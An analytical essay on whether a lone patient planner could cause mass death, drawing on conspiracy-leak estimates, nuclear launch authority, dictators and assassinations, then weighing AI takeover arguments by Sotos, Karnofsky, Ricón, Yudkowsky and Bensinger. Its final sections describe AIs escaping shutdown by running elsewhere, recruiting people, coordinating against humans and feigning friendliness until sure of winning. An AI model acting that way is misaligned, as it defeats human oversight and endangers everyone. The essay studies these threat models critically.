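Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. One was PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes took the number of people involved as 30,000 and the time to exposure as six years, which gave a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave a similar figure. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI, with an estimated 500 people involved, gave about 245 in a million.

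Grimes used the lowest value of p to calculate how many people could share a secret with less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. The last column of the table shows the results of the same formula for the highest value of p.

| Years of secrecy | People, at the lowest leak rate | People, at the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,521 | 42 |
| 50 | 251 | 4 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

A plan that has to stay secret for ten times as long can involve only about a tenth as many people. Spending decades on a difficult plan makes it more feasible but also makes it riskier to have helpers, so a patient plotter has to choose between more time and more helpers, a choice that a hasty one largely avoids.

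Readers criticised the original paper's equations and input values in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, then replaced an equation that was valid only if the number of conspirators stayed constant. The old equation implied that the chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. In the corrected version, the chance only rises. The figures in the table are for a constant number of people, so the correction doesn't affect them. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that a secret that has lasted thirty years is as likely to come out in the next year as a new one. The formula s / (s + h) rests on the same assumption.

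The values of p are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes counted whole institutions as conspirators, although most of their staff may have known nothing. If only 300 people had known about PRISM instead of 30,000, the estimate of p would be a hundred times higher. But Grimes also studied only secrets that came out, and including those that never did would lower p. Nobody can tell how large this error is, because nobody can count the secrets that were kept.

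Hagen also points out that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. In 2006, a technician at the telephone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Snowden produced proof. And many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. The 52 attacks in the FBI study suggest that both points apply to violent plots.

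Grimes's values are almost certainly too low for lone actors. Even the highest gives a person keeping a secret alone for fifty years only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but 26 per cent of the people in the study by Schuurman and colleagues revealed specific intentions, usually over a much shorter period. Employees keeping quiet about a programme at work are in a very different position from people who are angry enough to kill and want others to know why.

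A group still gives the police more to find. Schuurman and colleagues cite a study of 476 terrorist incidents in the United States in which groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors did. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, likewise reports that lone actors are harder to catch because they leave a smaller footprint. But lone actors can also do less. Schuurman and colleagues cite averages of 0.62 deaths per attack for lone actors and about 1.60 for groups, although lone actors in the United States have been considerably deadlier, perhaps because guns are easier to get there.

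Suppose a team of five makes both success and discovery five times as likely each year. With the earlier rates, its chance of ever succeeding would be 4.8 per cent, the same as one person's, but its chance of succeeding within 40 years would be 4.7 per cent instead of 2.7. In this example the team's only advantage is speed, which would matter a lot to someone with one lifetime but not to someone who never aged. But if one person couldn't do the task at all, even an ageless planner would have to accept the risk of recruiting people.

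### Can thinking replace trying?

Someone who only thought about a plan would have no failed tests for anyone to notice. The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone would be enough "thinkism". In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he criticizes predictions that a superintelligent AI would solve the great problems of science almost at once. He also criticizes an essay's suggestion that even humans could probably solve them "given hundreds of years to think about it".

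Kelly objects that the necessary facts often haven't been discovered yet. Nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about every scientific paper, because nobody has done the experiments that would settle it. Even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Many experiments also take months or years, and faster thinking can't speed up processes such as cell growth.

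*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but argues that better reasoners need fewer of them. A stronger mind might learn from ten experiments what a weaker one learns from a thousand. The essay gives examples of inventions that people could have made much earlier. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon flight with people on board came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but for most of that time nobody made a microscope that could show cells.

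These examples suggest that existing knowledge contains discoveries that nobody has noticed, and someone with unlimited time to read would be well placed to find some of them. But an ancient Greek who thought of the balloon would still have had to find a cloth that held hot air and didn't catch fire. The essay's other main example is weaker. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture only six pixels by seven, because they had seen pictures of him many times before. This shows how quickly people can recognise something familiar rather than how much they can discover from very little data.

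*Think Twice* also lists ways to speed up experiments, such as running many at once and doing the most useful ones first. A clever lone actor could choose experiments well, but running many at once takes equipment and people. The essay cites the Second World War as proof that research can go much faster than usual, but it attributes that speed partly to more money and more scientists, which one person working in secret would not have.

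The same dispute came up again in 2022, when Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could invent a way to kill everyone without many rounds of testing. *Contra EY*, a forum post written in response, cites how long earlier inventions took. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Mass-produced mRNA vaccines came 36 years after the first synthetic ones. The post concludes that a radically new technology takes about thirty years, however intelligent the inventor, because the physical world limits how fast the work can go.

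A commenter replied that those thirty years include long periods when few people were working on the problem or the right materials didn't exist. They also argued that a very capable mind in 1760 would have needed a great many experiments to understand nature, while one today could start with most of physics already worked out. On this view, the real disagreement is about whether people already have most of the knowledge a given project needs. That seems right, so the answer will differ from project to project. Another commenter thought an AI could probably run its experiments much faster than people do, but that a need for secrecy "might be a big constraint". Secrecy would constrain a lone human at least as much.

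Two predictions by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier show both the power and the limits of inference. In 1846, he worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and observers found Neptune within one degree of where he had said it would be. He later used the same kind of reasoning to explain irregularities in the orbit of Mercury, and predicted a planet he called Vulcan, which does not exist. Mercury's orbit seemed irregular because Newton's theory of gravity was slightly wrong, which nobody understood until Einstein's work in 1915. Le Verrier was just as clever the second time, but however hard he thought, he could not have told which planet was real without observations.

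A planner who couldn't test anything would get only one attempt at each step. Careful thought might raise each step's chance of working first time from 80 to 95 per cent, which would give a ten-step plan a 60 per cent chance of success. An ordinary planner with three tries at each step, and an 80 per cent chance on each try, would have a 92 per cent chance. Matching that without testing would require each step to be 99.2 per cent certain to work first time. Engineers do reach that sort of reliability, but mostly with designs that other people have already tested and fixed.

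## Could one person do it through high office or by setting others in motion?

A leader who can order the use of nuclear weapons, and can expect others to obey, is already able to cause a global catastrophe. Most of the obstacles that stop a lone actor don't apply. Such a leader doesn't have to hide from the police, learn physics or wonder whether the weapons work, since the state protects the program and thousands of other people have already built and tested the weapons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people. At 300,000 deaths each, 34 warheads would kill ten million, and the United States alone keeps well over a thousand ready for use.

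### Who can order a nuclear launch?

In the United States, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the president can ask military leaders for advice but doesn't need their approval or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Russian missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten of those minutes to decide how to respond. The president can also order a first strike, when no attack is under way and there is no such time limit.

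The policy was originally meant, in part, to make nuclear war less likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman wanted to limit his generals' power. Giving the decision to one civilian keeps it away from many officers, but leaves nobody with the legal power to stop that civilian.

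*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compared how all nine nuclear-armed states decide whether to use their weapons. It found that Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel expect a group to decide, even where the prime minister has the legal authority. France and Russia seem closest to the American system. China's decisions were thought to be more collective, though that may have changed under Xi Jinping. The Union of Concerned Scientists disagrees about Russia, describing a system meant to prevent one person from ordering a launch. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes.

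North Korea is the clearest case of one man controlling nuclear weapons. A 2022 law set up an organisation to help Kim Jong Un make nuclear decisions, but APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* concludes that he alone still has command. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the revised constitution strengthens his authority over the nuclear forces.

By these accounts, between three and five people in the world can each decide alone to launch nuclear weapons, depending on how one counts Russia and China. North Korea's arsenal is much smaller than the others and might not be enough to kill ten million people.

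### Would anyone refuse?

"Authority is not the same thing as ability," Lewis and Tertrais write. Almost every nuclear-armed state says it requires two people to act together at certain points in a launch. At least one American submarine captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if ordered to launch in peacetime. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would offer the president alternatives to an illegal order (Insinna, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*, 2017). CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn’t Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) also rejects the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons however they like.

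I wouldn't rely heavily on refusal, though. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to disobedience. Lewis and Tertrais think that military discipline would lead officers to follow the order in the vast majority of cases, and that even a completely irrational order might succeed during a crisis.

Suppose a launch requires ten people to obey an order. If each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an unexpected order, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If a crisis makes the order seem reasonable and each person's chance of refusing falls to 1 per cent, the chance that all ten obey rises to about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each decision as independent, although one person's refusal might encourage others. But the example shows how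 a president's real power to destroy could vary greatly from month to month while the legal authority stayed the same.

Much therefore depends on the leader's character. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty* reports that most American presidents were horrified when they saw the plans for nuclear war, and that many made nuclear threats but tried to avoid carrying them out. Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) argues that President Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to an unwise nuclear attack, and that the war in Iran has increased the danger. However, Dumbacher notes that Trump told the United Nations that countries can never use nuclear weapons because the world might end if they did.

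### What dictators have done without nuclear war

Leaders have also killed millions by much simpler means. Between five and nine million people died in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, after Joseph Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain. His secret police shot about 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and well over a million prisoners died in labour camps. Estimates of the deaths in Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

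Stalin, Hitler and Mao could cause so much harm because millions of people worked for them, out of belief, ambition or fear. They were skilled politicians, but there is no reason to think that any of them had the extraordinary intellect described in Yudkowsky's law of mad science. Stalin left his seminary without graduating, Hitler twice failed to get into art school, and Mao had worked as an assistant in a university library.

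That help depended on the leader's stated purpose. Mao wanted to turn China into an industrial power, and officials who would never have joined a plan to starve the country took part in one that was supposed to make it rich. A ruler who openly wanted everyone dead would find very few helpers. Dictators' death tolls therefore show how much harm people will help cause for a purpose they accept, which may be much more than they would help cause for an omnicidal leader. Nuclear weapons are a worrying exception, because the officers who receive a launch order can't see the motive behind it.

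### Do malevolent people reach power?

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that malevolent people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. It defines them as people with very high levels of some of four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Its examples include Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. Althaus and Baumann think such people may be overrepresented because several of these traits come with an obsession with power and may also help in getting it.

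They acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm, and that political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does. In reply, they point to leaders such as Kemal Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew, who gained power in fairly autocratic systems but did much less harm with it. I find this moderately persuasive, although these leaders differed from the more harmful ones in country and period as well as personality.

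They argue that studies of psychopathy tend to miss the most dangerous people, who could include a patient planner. Doctors mostly diagnose people whose behaviour has already got them into serious trouble, and many study participants are prisoners. An equally callous person with good self-control and a pleasant manner might never see a psychiatrist or a judge.

But very few malevolent people ever lead a country, even if malevolence is common among leaders. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), a study of assassinations, uses a list of 2,440 national leaders who held power between 1875 and 2004. That is about 19 new leaders a year, or 750 in forty years. Suppose that 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people are malevolent, and that 10 per cent of leaders are. Malevolent people would then be about 11 times as likely as others to lead a country, but only about one in a million of them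 would become a leader in those forty years.

### Could a planner count on getting there?

Most malevolent people never try to lead a country, so a determined planner would have much better odds than one in a million, but the odds would still be poor. Fourteen people have been president of the United States since 1945, or about seven in a forty-year career. If 10,000 Americans seriously wanted the job during that time, their average chance would be 0.07 per cent. Someone a hundred times as likely to succeed as the average candidate would still fail 93 per cent of the time. Many of the other candidates would also be good planners.

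Success also depends on events that nobody controls. When the Russian monarchy fell in early 1917, Stalin was 38 and in exile in Siberia. He could not have risen as he did without the First World War, the revolution and Lenin's early death. Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, tried politics but won hardly any votes.

A big advantage of seeking office over plotting alone is that it's legal. The planner has to hide only a motive, so the yearly chance that discovery ends the plan could be very low. A failure is also less likely to end the plan, because a candidate who loses an election can usually stand again. Loss of resolve may be a bigger problem, since the planner would have to spend decades winning allies and pretending to care about the public without coming to care. A planner who never aged could try many more times, although voters would presumably notice that the planner wasn't getting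 older.

### Do individual leaders change what happens?

Reaching office wouldn't help the planner much if leaders had little effect on events. The novelist Leo Tolstoy thought they had little, and that historians credit famous men with events beyond anyone's control, but the historian Thomas Carlyle thought a few great individuals largely determine history.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests whether national leaders affect economic growth by comparing growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. It uses these deaths because their timing was unrelated to the economy, whereas other changes of leader can happen because the economy is doing badly.

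When leaders died, economic growth changed by more than chance would explain. A leader one standard deviation better than another adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make an economy about 16 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The effect was detectable only in autocracies, and was largest where the ruler had no parties or legislature to contend with.

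*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant, which makes it harder to say which leaders were responsible. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a difference that shows up across 57 deaths can be too small to distinguish from the ordinary fluctuations of one country's economy.

Neither study is strong evidence about mass killing. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that they could have missed a real effect. The finding most relevant to the planner is that institutions limit what leaders can do. A leader can do the most harm with ordinary powers in the countries with the fewest constraints, but a planner who started in a democracy would have to remove the constraints as well as win office. American nuclear policy is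 an exception, because the president alone can order a nuclear attack, even though Congress and the courts can restrain the president in most other matters.

### Could a small act set off a catastrophe?

Someone who never gained office might instead try to provoke the people who hold it. Kallenborn and Ackerman include this possibility among three ways in which terrorists might cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They compare the three by how much capability each would take and how much each would depend on circumstances:

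| Pathway | What it involves | Capability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Causing the catastrophe directly, or provoking states into causing it | Extremely high | Lower for a direct attack, high for provoking states |
| Existential spoiler | Stopping a protective measure, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid | Often modest | Very high, because another disaster must already be on its way |
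| Systemic harm | An attack with another aim that leaves the world less able or willing to deal with other dangers | Often modest | Very high |

Pathways that require less capability tend to depend more on circumstances. Sabotaging an asteroid mission would do little lasting harm unless an asteroid was about to hit the Earth, and astronomers know of no large one that is. Systemic harm is even less useful to a planner, because by definition the attackers don't intend the wider disaster. For example, a government might respond to an attack by restricting research it later needs.

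Provoking a war looks like the best way for someone with little power to use the strength of states. But Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that this would work only if particular officials reacted in particular ways, and probably only when relations between their countries were already very tense. They also conclude that terrorists could in theory destroy humanity but are extremely unlikely to. That is a much higher threshold than ten million deaths. A war could kill far more than ten million people without destroying civilisation, so this danger must be more likely than the one they assessed.

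### Gavrilo Princip

The stock example is Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Within six weeks, most of Europe's great powers were at war. The First World War killed between 15 and 20 million people, so Princip passed the threshold of ten million deaths if the whole war is attributed to him.

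Princip acted with a group of young conspirators rather than alone, and men connected to Serbian military intelligence had armed them. He was also very lucky. Another member of the group had already attacked the archduke that morning and failed. Princip got his chance only because the archduke's driver later took a wrong turn and stopped close to him.

The events that followed were even further beyond his control. Austria-Hungary had to decide to attack Serbia, which it did a month later. Germany had to promise its support, Russia had to mobilise, Germany had to invade Belgium and France, and Britain had to join in. If each of these five decisions had an even chance of going the way it did, the chance of all five was about 3 per cent. Some historians would put it much higher, because the alliances and war plans were already in place, and others lower, because Europe had got through several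 similar crises without a general war.

Princip wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule, and there is no sign that he was trying to start a world war. Critics usually object to treating him as a model because nobody could have planned what followed, and I think they are right. Dangerous moments can be hard to recognise, so waiting for one may not improve a planner's odds. In May 1914, the most senior official at the British Foreign Office wrote that he had not seen such calm waters in his time there. A planner would also probably get only one attempt. The police seized Princip at once, and he died in prison before the war ended.

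We also remember Princip because of what followed, while many assassins whose crimes had no such consequences are forgotten. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. To measure the effect of the killings, they compared the successful attempts with those in which the assassin used a weapon but the leader survived, since whether a leader dies in such an attack depends largely on luck. In 1939, for example, the carpenter Georg Elser, who had worked alone on his plan for about a year, failed to kill Hitler because bad weather made Hitler leave a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before the bomb exploded.

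Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Killing a democratic leader made no such difference. Small conflicts tended to get worse after a successful assassination, and there was weaker evidence that large wars ended sooner. Because most attempts fail, and failures seem to have small effects in the opposite direction, the average attempt did little to make either democracy or war more likely.

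This partly supports the British politician Benjamin Disraeli's 1865 claim that assassination "has never changed the history of the world", although the results for autocrats show that he exaggerated. But averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. The data also exclude the archduke, because he was the heir and not the ruler. As far as anyone can tell, none of the 59 killings led to ten million deaths, but that record is still compatible with a chance of up to 5 per cent per killing, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

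Princip's act had enormous results, but his destructive capability was very small, because the same act in another year would almost certainly not have started a world war.

### Whose capability is it?

Deciding how much of the harm to attribute to one person is harder when thousands of others obey. Game theorists can divide credit using a method called the Shapley value. They imagine the people involved arriving one at a time in a random order, and give all the credit to the person whose arrival first makes the outcome possible. Each person's share is the average credit they receive over every possible order.

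Suppose a launch needs a leader and nine officers, all of them essential. Whoever arrives last completes the group, so each of the ten gets 10 per cent of the credit. Now suppose the leader needs only one officer, and any of the nine would do. The leader then gets the credit in every order of arrival except those where the leader comes first, so the leader's share is 90 per cent and each officer's is about 1 per cent. Everyone acts the same way in both cases, and the leader's share is larger only because the officers are easier to replace.

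By this measure, dictators are responsible for most of what their governments do if they can easily find other people to carry out their orders and nobody else would have given those orders. The historian Stephen Kotkin has argued that if Stalin had died in the 1920s, the forced collectivisation of Soviet farms would almost certainly not have happened. If Kotkin is right, Stalin was responsible for a very large share of the famine deaths that followed, even though he needed an enormous number of helpers.

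Officers who help to kill millions are not innocent just because somebody else would have done it. And even if a leader played a large part in causing the deaths, the power to cause them is not a personal ability. An American president loses the authority to order a nuclear launch at noon on the day a successor takes over, but remains just as intelligent and determined.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks worrying about lone maniacs distracts people from the institutions that create most of the risk. CSER, the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power." In a Burlington Gazette interview, *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames a few rich and powerful groups, including the military-industrial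 complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, rather than human nature.

Kemp is right about nuclear weapons, since only states have them and two states own nearly 90 per cent. His argument is weaker for a technology that spreads. An institution may create something dangerous that individuals later learn to make or use, as Bostrom imagines in his story of easily made nuclear weapons. So even if institutions produce most of the risk today, how much harm one person could do with their technology remains an open question.

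His concern about how much power there is to get is also close to Althaus and Baumann's concern about who gets it, because a malevolent leader is far more dangerous in an institution that nobody can check. Better checks would help with both problems, and they don't require anyone to work out which candidates are secretly malevolent.

Lewis and Tertrais suggest requiring the US president, when there is time, to consult the vice-president, the defence secretary and the country's most senior military officer before using nuclear weapons, though none of the three would have a veto. They found no evidence that adversaries take a country's threats less seriously when its leaders have to decide together. Several bills in Congress would go further and restrict a first strike, but Dumbacher thinks they are unlikely to make progress, even though 61 per cent of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable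 with leaving the decision to one person.

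## Would a catastrophe need advanced AI?

A global catastrophe doesn't require advanced AI, since a president could cause one by ordering a large nuclear attack with technology from the 1960s. It is less clear how much an AI acting on its own would add to the danger from people. Most of the argument about that concerns superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

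Sotos, whose formula estimates how long civilisation would last if many people could end it, thinks a superintelligence would add very little to the danger. He separates an intelligence from the systems it can use to affect the world, such as weapons, laboratories or even words. An intelligence with no connection to any of these is harmless, however clever. A large asteroid could kill nearly everyone without any intelligence, and snakes kill about 100,000 people a year with tiny brains. Stalin was dangerous because he was in charge of the Soviet security services, and Sotos points out that the same brain in Switzerland could not have killed a million people.

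People already have access to the most dangerous systems. Sotos therefore expects every threat from a superintelligence to appear first as a threat from people using what he calls "savant" software, which beats humans at only one or a few things. He argues that savant software must come before superintelligence because a superintelligence would, by definition, have all the savants' abilities.

However, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predicts that developers will build general reasoners before they can build narrow systems that match experts across a whole science. If he is right, the savants may still come first, but people may have little time to deal with them before something more capable arrives.

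### How much difference does one more actor make?

Sotos uses his formula to compare the median lifetime of civilisation with and without a superintelligence. He first assumes that the machine is exactly as dangerous as each of the N people who can already end civilisation, with the same yearly chance P of doing so. Adding it changes N to N + 1, and the median lifetime falls by about:

0.69 / (N × (N + 1) × P)

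If 3,000 people each have a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median lifetime is 231 years, and the machine shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 such people, the median lifetime is 23 years, and the machine shortens it by less than seven hours. The loss is about a hundred times smaller with ten times as many people because each new actor adds a smaller share of the total risk and the lifetime is already shorter.

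But these tiny losses depend on the machine being no more dangerous than one person. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he calculates is equivalent to 50,000 more people at one in a million each. He doesn't give the resulting lifetimes, but they follow from his formula:

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without the machine | Loss from a machine as dangerous as one person | Median lifetime with a 5 per cent machine |
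|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350,000 years | 116,000 years | 13.5 years |
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | Under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

With 3,000 capable people, the machine cuts the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13, a substantial reduction. If Sotos's earlier count was right and only the leaders of the United States and Russia can end civilisation, the first row matters most, and nearly all the danger would come from the machine.

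A 5 per cent machine would shorten the median lifetime by less than a tenth only if there were roughly 450,000 capable people. With that many, civilisation would have a median lifetime of only about 18 months even without the machine. His conclusion therefore holds only if the number of capable people is enormous or the machine is fairly mild.

Sotos chose 5 per cent a year to favour the opposing view. In a 2008 survey, researchers who study existential risk put the total chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5 per cent. Spread evenly over 92 years, this is about 0.06 per cent a year, and with 3,000 capable people it would reduce the median lifetime from 231 years to 195. But the survey estimate allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence this century, so the danger from one that existed would be higher.

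He responds to the possibility of a more dangerous machine by arguing that 50,000 people with the ability to end civilisation are a nearer and likelier prospect than software that wants to kill everyone. He adds that if people already had a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even the most dangerous machine could add only 1 percentage point. That is true, but 3,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance a year would have only a 6 per cent chance of doing it in 20 years. Adding a machine with a 5 per cent chance a year would raise the total to 66 per cent.

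The argument therefore depends on how many people can end civilisation, and Sotos's larger figures are the weakest part of his work. His practical advice is more convincing. He recommends assuming the worst about whoever or whatever is in control, and limiting the damage they could do with the systems they can reach. The United States has spent decades adding safeguards to its nuclear weapons for this reason. Such safeguards would help against both malicious people and malicious machines, so they make sense even if he has underestimated the machines.

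### Could AIs win without being smarter than us?

Sotos counts a superintelligence as one actor, but software is easy to copy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases his argument on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He assumes that each AI can do only what a capable person could do working remotely from a computer, and argues that the danger would come from their number.

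Developing such a system takes much more computing power than running it, and the developer would still have the computers afterwards. Karnofsky uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the same computing power could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, and might grow to number billions. Karnofsky assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036. He notes that a later date would make the figures larger, so an earlier one should make them smaller.

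A lone planner would need about 300 million years to do as much work as 300 million AI copies do in one year. Even if the planner never aged, the world would change beyond recognition long before the work was finished. In this respect, Karnofsky's AIs are much more like a large country than a lone actor.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could pay or persuade people to act for them, and could find somewhere safe to run before anyone realised what was happening. He is answering the common objection that software has no body and that we could simply switch it off. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though the attackers couldn't touch anything on Earth.

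He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too and can still break out quickly once people see a chance of winning. He also does not think it would help much if many companies and governments had their own AIs, because those AIs might side with each other against humans.

This last reply depends on Karnofsky's explicit assumption that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves it to other essays to discuss why this might happen. Eight billion humans have far more labour than his first few hundred million AIs, but they have never united to destroy civilisation, because they want different things and don't trust each other. Identical copies of an AI might agree much more easily, but they might also compete if each cared only about the task its own user had given it.

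Sotos's formula can't settle this, because it treats actors as independent, and copies of one program would tend to behave alike. If it counted 300 million copies as separate people, each with a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, it would give civilisation an implausible median lifetime of about 20 hours. It makes more sense to treat the copies as one actor with an enormous workforce, and to ask how likely that actor is to want a catastrophe.

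In *Set Sail For Fail?*, José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, also tries to make the case without superintelligence. He assumes no revolutionary new technology, no AI that rapidly improves itself, and no powers of persuasion beyond those of the best human con artist. He imagines a company the size of Google whose employees can read each other's minds, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than normal. He thinks such a company could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

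Ricón agrees with Sotos that an AI's surroundings matter a lot. An AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle couldn't do anything interesting, and one in seventeenth-century London wouldn't get far either. He also doubts that intelligence can overcome every obstacle. A genius is no better than anyone else at guessing a fair coin toss, and no amount of persuasive skill could have convinced Germany in the 1930s that only paperclips mattered. Hitler succeeded partly because many Germans already felt the humiliation he exploited.

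Even so, a small advantage can be enough to win a contest. A chess player who chooses slightly better at each move is almost certain to win a long game. Ricón concludes that the odds in a conflict between AI and humanity are not fixed, and that making the world harder to take over might be easier than ensuring that every AI has good goals.

### The case that intelligence itself is the danger

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks the main danger is a mind far more capable than ours. In a MIRI essay, he argues that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. The program AlphaZero learned Go only by playing against itself, and within about a day it surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

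He also argues that a much smarter mind could learn from less evidence than people need. A yes-or-no answer can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so 20 perfectly chosen questions could identify the right explanation out of about a million. Human scientists usually need far more evidence than that. However, this is only a theoretical limit, and the calculation doesn't show that any real mind could get close to it or that the world would provide the answers quickly.

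Yudkowsky disagrees with Sotos most directly about access. He claims that a sufficiently capable mind with almost any useful connection to the outside world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power, and would soon stop needing human infrastructure. Sotos's reply to this kind of argument is that even a perfect plan may need physical things that don't exist yet, and that people could interfere during the time it takes to make them.

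The disagreement is about whether the only dangerous systems are those people have already built, or whether a superintelligence could quickly create new ones. If it could, guarding the existing ones would not be enough. Yudkowsky is surely right that a much better inventor would find things we haven't thought of, but he gives much less evidence that it could build them quickly and without anyone noticing.

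Yudkowsky also thinks people would have only one chance to get the first dangerously capable AI right. Scientists usually solve hard problems by trying again after they fail, but nobody could try again if the first failure killed everyone. A lone human plotter faces a similar problem, since one mistake can lead to arrest. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to avoid this risk by appearing friendly until it is almost certain to win.

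Bensinger thinks the danger lies in plans powerful enough to achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as creating a software copy of a human brain that runs very fast. If someone picked one at random from all such possible plans and carried it out, he thinks it would very probably kill everyone. Most of these plans would involve gathering enormous resources and removing anyone who might get in the way, even if the goal were harmless.

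One reader objected that the shortest such plan would probably be to build a dangerous AI and follow its instructions, which would make the argument partly circular. Another pointed out that people have carried out a great many plans and none has killed everyone. Before testing the first atomic bomb, scientists checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Bensinger thinks we have survived so far because human plans are weak and come from people with broadly similar values and ways of thinking.

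A third reader accepted that minds could become far more intelligent than ours but questioned whether this would happen suddenly. The reader compared this to buildings, which could be much taller than they are, though nobody expects the tallest to jump from about 500 metres to 50,000. Bensinger told another reader, who expected fast but steady progress, that his argument doesn't depend on an overnight jump. He said that two and a half years of working with AIs that matched human scientists but couldn't yet destroy the world would hardly change his estimate of the danger, although six years would make him noticeably more hopeful.

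If Bensinger is right about plans, a person who obtained a dangerous one could be as dangerous as a machine. But he doesn't expect people to come up with such plans themselves. Whether they could with enough time is close to the original question about the patient planner.

### Would unlimited time close the gap?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, believes people could understand anything an AI could. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that a brain, like a computer, can in principle run any program, limited only by its speed and memory. People could increase both with the same technology they used to build a faster computer. Deutsch therefore calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain.

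Martin Rees, who imagined the doomsday buttons, thinks some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that if understanding something took a special piece of brain, that piece would work by sending and receiving signals. An artificial device that sent the same signals could do the same job, so people could add whatever they lacked.

If Deutsch is right, unlimited time would remove one of the two limits, and notebooks would help with the other. But his claim is about what people could eventually understand, not how quickly. He also allows for people upgrading their brains with whatever technology an AI uses. The planner in the original question must work without advanced AI, so those upgrades might not be allowed.

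Patel doubted that people could easily expand their brains. He noted that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that all of them except people with serious brain damage could have, if they had learned enough of the right culture and wanted to do it. His claim is hard to test, because anyone who fails might not have wanted it enough.

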